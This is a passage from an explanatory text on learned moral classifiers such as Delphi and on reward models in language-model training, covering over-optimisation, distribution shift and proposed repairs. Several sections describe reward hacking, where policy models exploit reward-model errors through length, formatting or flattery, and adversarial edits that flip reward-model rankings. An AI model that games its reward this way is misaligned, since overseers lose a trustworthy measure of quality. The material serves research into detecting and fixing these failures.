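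Label definitions can change along with the text. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so anyone comparing its labels with older ones has to decide how the categories correspond.

### When the crowd itself is wrong

The failures so far are cases where a classifier did not predict what people would say. A second objection applies even when it predicts them perfectly. Let f be the classifier's verdict on a case, m the majority judgment of the people who supplied the labels, and t the verdict that is morally right, assuming there is one. Then

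P(f ≠ t) ≤ P(f ≠ m) + P(m ≠ t)

Better models and more varied training data reduce the first term on the right but not the second. As with biased labels, a test scored against the majority's answers cannot detect the second term.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) press this second objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, calling such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that averaging people's guesses works for the weight of an ox because someone can check the weight, but moral questions have no such check. Majorities have supported slavery and still support discrimination against Roma in parts of Europe. Societies changed such views through dissent and debate, whereas a trained model gives people nobody to argue with or hold responsible. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the critique, says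 that many of these points also apply to ETHICS.

They also question whether the data are about morality at all. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is health advice. Jiang and colleagues include such cases on purpose, citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may suit a study of norms, but an agent cannot weigh rudeness, danger and cruelty properly if it treats them as one category.

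Jiang and colleagues mainly reply that Delphi is descriptive, because it predicts what people judge and does not tell anyone what to do. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding common patterns in many people's moral judgments. They also argue that learning from examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own principles. Talat and colleagues answer that any system which issues moral verdicts is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend.

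That answer goes too far when Delphi only predicts judgments, since pollsters can report that most Americans condemn an action without condemning it themselves. Delphi's outputs did read like verdicts, because they were worded as "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would call this wrong." But the defence that Delphi only describes opinion fails once a program acts on the score, because the majority's judgment then decides what the program does. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text games, and its own developers used it to choose sentences for stories.

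Rawls later argued that general principles must also correct common opinion, and Jiang and colleagues agree. Their human rights test already applies this idea by counting any disagreement with the Universal Declaration as an error, regardless of crowdworkers' opinions. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on provocative queries from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its output shows which rules and predictions conflicted, so a critic can dispute a particular step. This partly meets the demand for contestable judgments, although the researchers still choose the rules.

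Talat and colleagues would prefer to build in specific safety mechanisms, like seat belts in a car, without any model of morality. This works where designers can list the dangers in advance, but an agent that can type any command into a game, or carry out open-ended tasks, will meet situations that no list covers. Without a moral classifier, the adventure-game agent still followed a standard, the game's score, which often rewarded harmful actions.

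## Reward models scoring a language model that keeps changing

Developers train a reward model on answers from one version of a language model, then use its scores to train the next version. This training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the reward model wrongly scores high, so the language model's answers move away from the text the reward model learned from. This is covariate shift caused by the reward model's own scores.

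### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest use of a reward model involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 16 answers, the calculation has three steps:

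1. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
3. Quality contributes half of the variance in scores, so on average half of a high score is quality. The chosen answer's quality is about 1.25 above average.

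A perfect reward model would have achieved a quality gain of 1.77. If the answers are unfamiliar to the reward model and this doubles the error's standard deviation to 2, the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so the winning score rises from 2.50 to about 3.95. Quality contributes only a fifth of the variance, so the gain in quality falls to about 0.79, although a developer who watched only the scores would see an improvement.

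### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested whether reward models make more errors on unfamiliar text. They used a public reward model that compares two summaries of a text. To create a distribution shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. Translation should not change which summary is better.

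| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. The experiment did not test why. One possible reason is that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, an error that the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out, whereas errors in judging the individual summaries generally don't. The reward model may also rely little on the prompt, since even random prompts hurt accuracy less than the team expected. Some signs of a good summary, such as fluent writing, are visible without the original text.

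The difference matters because training shifts the policy model's answers, the input to which this reward model was more sensitive, while users' prompts stay much the same.

In a second test, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they damaged the summaries slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent, but this doesn't mean the model judged the summaries well, because a model that guesses and reports 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated. A policy model in training probably produces slightly unfamiliar text first, which is where the reward model's confidence is least useful for detecting its errors. The evidence comes from one fairly small reward model and one task, and random word changes are very different from the changes that training produces.

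### Why quality rises and then falls

In the best-of-16 example, choosing from more answers always helps. With 1,000 answers and an error of standard deviation 1, quality would rise by 2.29. Noise of this kind reduces the gain from selection but never turns it into a loss.

Stronger selection can instead lower the average gain if the reward model is much less accurate on a few of the answers, because it favors the rare answers that the model misjudges most. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is of an unusual kind for which the error has a standard deviation of 5. When choosing from 16 answers, the developer picks an unusual one about 5% of the time, and the average gain is about 1.20. When choosing from 1,000, the developer picks an unusual one about 84% of the time, and the average gain falls to about 0.65.

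Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a decline, which they call over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

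They measured how far the policy model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. If π(y) is the new probability of an answer y and π₀(y) the old one, this is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 answers and 5.91 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain R followed one of two curves:

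- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, while the small reward model's own score keeps going up. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

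Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy model five times as large started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar answers to be the main cause of the decline, though they did not test this separately. Their gold model stands in for perfectly consistent people, so the experiment leaves out any over-optimisation against annotators' mistakes.

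These were small models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain grew in line with √(log M). They also proved, for a simplified model, that the gain cannot exceed

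σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful distance from the starting model therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by just 41%.

The exact form of the curve is less certain, because for the smallest reward model √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and plain log M explained 99.0%. With either form, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had written, so they did not test a policy model that learns to write new kinds of answer.

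### Length, format and agreement

If annotators often preferred longer answers, neater layouts or replies that agreed with the user, a reward model can learn to use those features as shortcuts. A policy model trained on its scores then produces more of them, whether or not they improve the answer. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

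Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found a formatting shortcut in the RewardBench test. In every maths item, the better answer had its result in a box and the worse one had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned something about the maths too.

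The swap was one of 28 changes that should not have affected which answer was better. Others added typos, paraphrased the text or put quotation marks around it. All ten leading reward models in the study lost accuracy, and some of the more adversarial changes pushed it below 50%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for changes that reverse a ranking. One method found the words that most affected a score and had GPT-4o replace them with others of similar meaning until the ranking flipped. The other gave the better answer a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse answer a statement that it was helpful and safe. Both methods succeeded on all four reward models tested, including two of the strongest public ones. Because the search continued until it worked, the results show that such weaknesses exist but not how often ordinary text triggers them. A person might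 also reasonably mark down an answer that comes with a warning.

The paper's best repair uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. A small added component learns to adjust the score based on these features. For one strong reward model, this restored the right ranking for 81.3% of safety pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of paraphrased ones. The paper tested the repair only on benchmarks and did not use it to train a policy model.

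### Whether a benchmark score predicts good training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it. Part of the drop comes from the test's design, because in most items the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four instead of two. A model that judges 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

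Scores on the new test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. They were less informative about reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues found that results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy model came from different families of language models. Picking the reward model with the highest score is therefore risky. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policy models.

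A fixed benchmark contains answers that other models wrote before training began, so it can't include the answers a particular policy model learns to produce while training against a particular reward model.

### Process reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides reward models for mathematics and other reasoning into outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step, which gives the policy model feedback on where a solution went wrong. However, step labels are harder to collect, and a badly designed step reward is easier to exploit.

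Early results on unfamiliar problems were encouraging. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to choose the best of 100 solutions to each of 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, and the process reward model did better than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), process reward models trained on a weaker model's solutions still helped choose among a stronger model's solutions.

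Reasoning models are a larger change because they write long drafts before answering, in which they check their work, change direction and comment on their own progress. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), process reward models improved the results of ordinary mathematical models but did not help reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. The study covered seven language models and used the rewards to guide answers, not to train a model.

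Dontsov and colleagues then examined the internal features of one process reward model. About 80% of the reasoning features they analysed responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than mathematical content. This fits their explanation that the reward model had learned what a standard solution looks like, but the number of such features does not measure how much they affect the score. Another possible cause is that reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. A reward model may correctly give the abandoned step a low score but wrongly reject the whole solution because of it. Removing abandoned steps before scoring would help distinguish these explanations.

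### Repairs to the reward model

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. On a difficult set of chat questions, the changes in reWordBench then lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 without the penalty. More than half of that improvement came from accuracy on the original questions falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the changed questions rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. The team also used the reward model to align a language model, whose answers beat those obtained with an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

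*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that targets several shortcuts at once. Simple rules measure each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as flattery from 0 to 10. During training, PRISM penalises any correlation between these features and the reward. It also requires a slightly larger gap in score between two answers with similar features, which encourages the reward model to use other differences between them.

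The resulting reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, a test designed to expose reliance on style. It had the highest average accuracy of the models compared, 71.0%. But on the Hard items, where style favours the worse answer, it scored 46.9%, which is worse than guessing and below another model's 53.0%. A near-zero correlation is also not always desirable, since some questions need long answers. PRISM's list of features also includes helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

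Ye and colleagues used PRISM to choose the best of eight answers and to train a policy model with direct preference optimisation. In both tests, PRISM gave higher win rates than ordinary reward models. Neither is a severe test of over-optimisation, because choosing from eight answers allows little selection and the preference training used answers from the starting model.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for reliance on shortcuts without needing a score for each one. It makes versions of the preferred answer with plainer formatting, fewer stock phrases or a more neutral tone, and checks how much the reward model's score gap between the preferred and rejected answers changes. If the gap changes a lot, the preference probably depends on style, so the comparison gets less weight in training. For example, if the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8, the weight falls from 1 to 0.6. It falls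 further if the ranking flips, but never below 0.1.

DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard items from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model improved only to chance level. DynaCF has to update the weights during training. When Liu and colleagues fixed them beforehand, accuracy fell to 38.5%, probably because an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the method is meant to detect. They tested DynaCF only on benchmarks.

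### A repair tested by reinforcement learning

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward only from the first. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. Another network is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, while CausalRM's training makes that prediction as hard as possible, so that information about quality ends up in the first part.

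Researchers compared four reward models on unfamiliar maths problems. They used each one to train a policy model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how many unfamiliar problems the policy model solved. Before this training, the policy model solved 80.0%.

| Reward model | Accuracy in ranking pairs of solutions | Problems solved by the policy model after training |
|---|---|---|
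| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models scored within a point of one another at ranking solutions, yet the policy models trained against them differed by almost 39 points. The scores InfoRM gave kept rising during training while the policy model's accuracy collapsed. A developer who had tested only the reward models would have had no reason to expect this.

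CausalRM also did well in tests of two shortcuts. Its average reward hardly varied with the length of a maths solution, whereas the other reward models tended to give long solutions lower rewards. Reward models can therefore be biased against long answers as well as towards them, and a correction that assumes long answers always score too high would make a bias against them worse.

To test for agreement, the team added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained and tested without the phrase, while CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate. This is weak evidence about real flattery, because a fixed opening is a much simpler feature than agreement with a user's false belief.

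The word "causal" also overstates what the method guarantees. As with the pictures of stars and moons, a shortcut that always predicts the right label can't be detected from the training data. The second network removes useful information from the part that the reward ignores, but it doesn't stop length or formatting from entering the part that the reward uses. The training results are a better reason to use CausalRM, though they cover only maths problems and everyday dialogue.

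### Ensembles, penalties and fresh comparisons

Other fixes change how developers use reward models. An ensemble combines the scores of several models, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error's variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the gain in quality from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers or a penalty for an unfamiliar dialect. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the gain rises only to 1.39.

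Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that included training a policy model and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. One of the studies, by Jacob Eisenstein and others, found that ensembles did not eliminate the problem.

A penalty for moving far from the starting model is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer trains the policy model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence

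where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. With λ = 1, a three-point advantage in reward makes one answer about 20 times as likely relative to another as it was before. With λ = 3, the factor is only 2.7.

Gao and colleagues tested this penalty in reinforcement learning. It made the gold score level off sooner, but the score was no better than without the penalty at any given distance from the starting model. The effect was much like stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Because the penalty treats all movement away from the starting model alike, it limits the benefit from a good reward model as well as the damage from a bad one.

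Direct preference optimisation has a similar penalty built in, but the penalty does not prevent the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in policy models trained this way. Adding a correction for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Developers can address the shift itself by collecting fresh preference comparisons of the current policy model's answers, retraining the reward model on them, and repeating this as training continues. If retraining made the unfamiliar answers in the best-of-16 example familiar to the reward model, the gain in quality would recover from 0.79 to 1.25.

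Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round. Dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so sixteen rounds would add 2.77βd, twice the 1.39βd from four. The estimate was calculated rather than measured in training, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It must fail when rounds become so short that they leave too few comparisons for each new reward model. Fresh data also doesn't reduce ordinary noise in the scores.

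The larger datasets in the 2026 experiments don't test this repair, because all of their comparisons came from the starting model. A direct test would have two developers collect the same number of comparisons, one all at the start and the other throughout training, and then have people judge the final answers. During ordinary training, a developer can have people compare a small sample of the policy model's latest answers and check how often the reward model agrees. If agreement falls while the reward keeps rising, the reward model needs new data before training continues.
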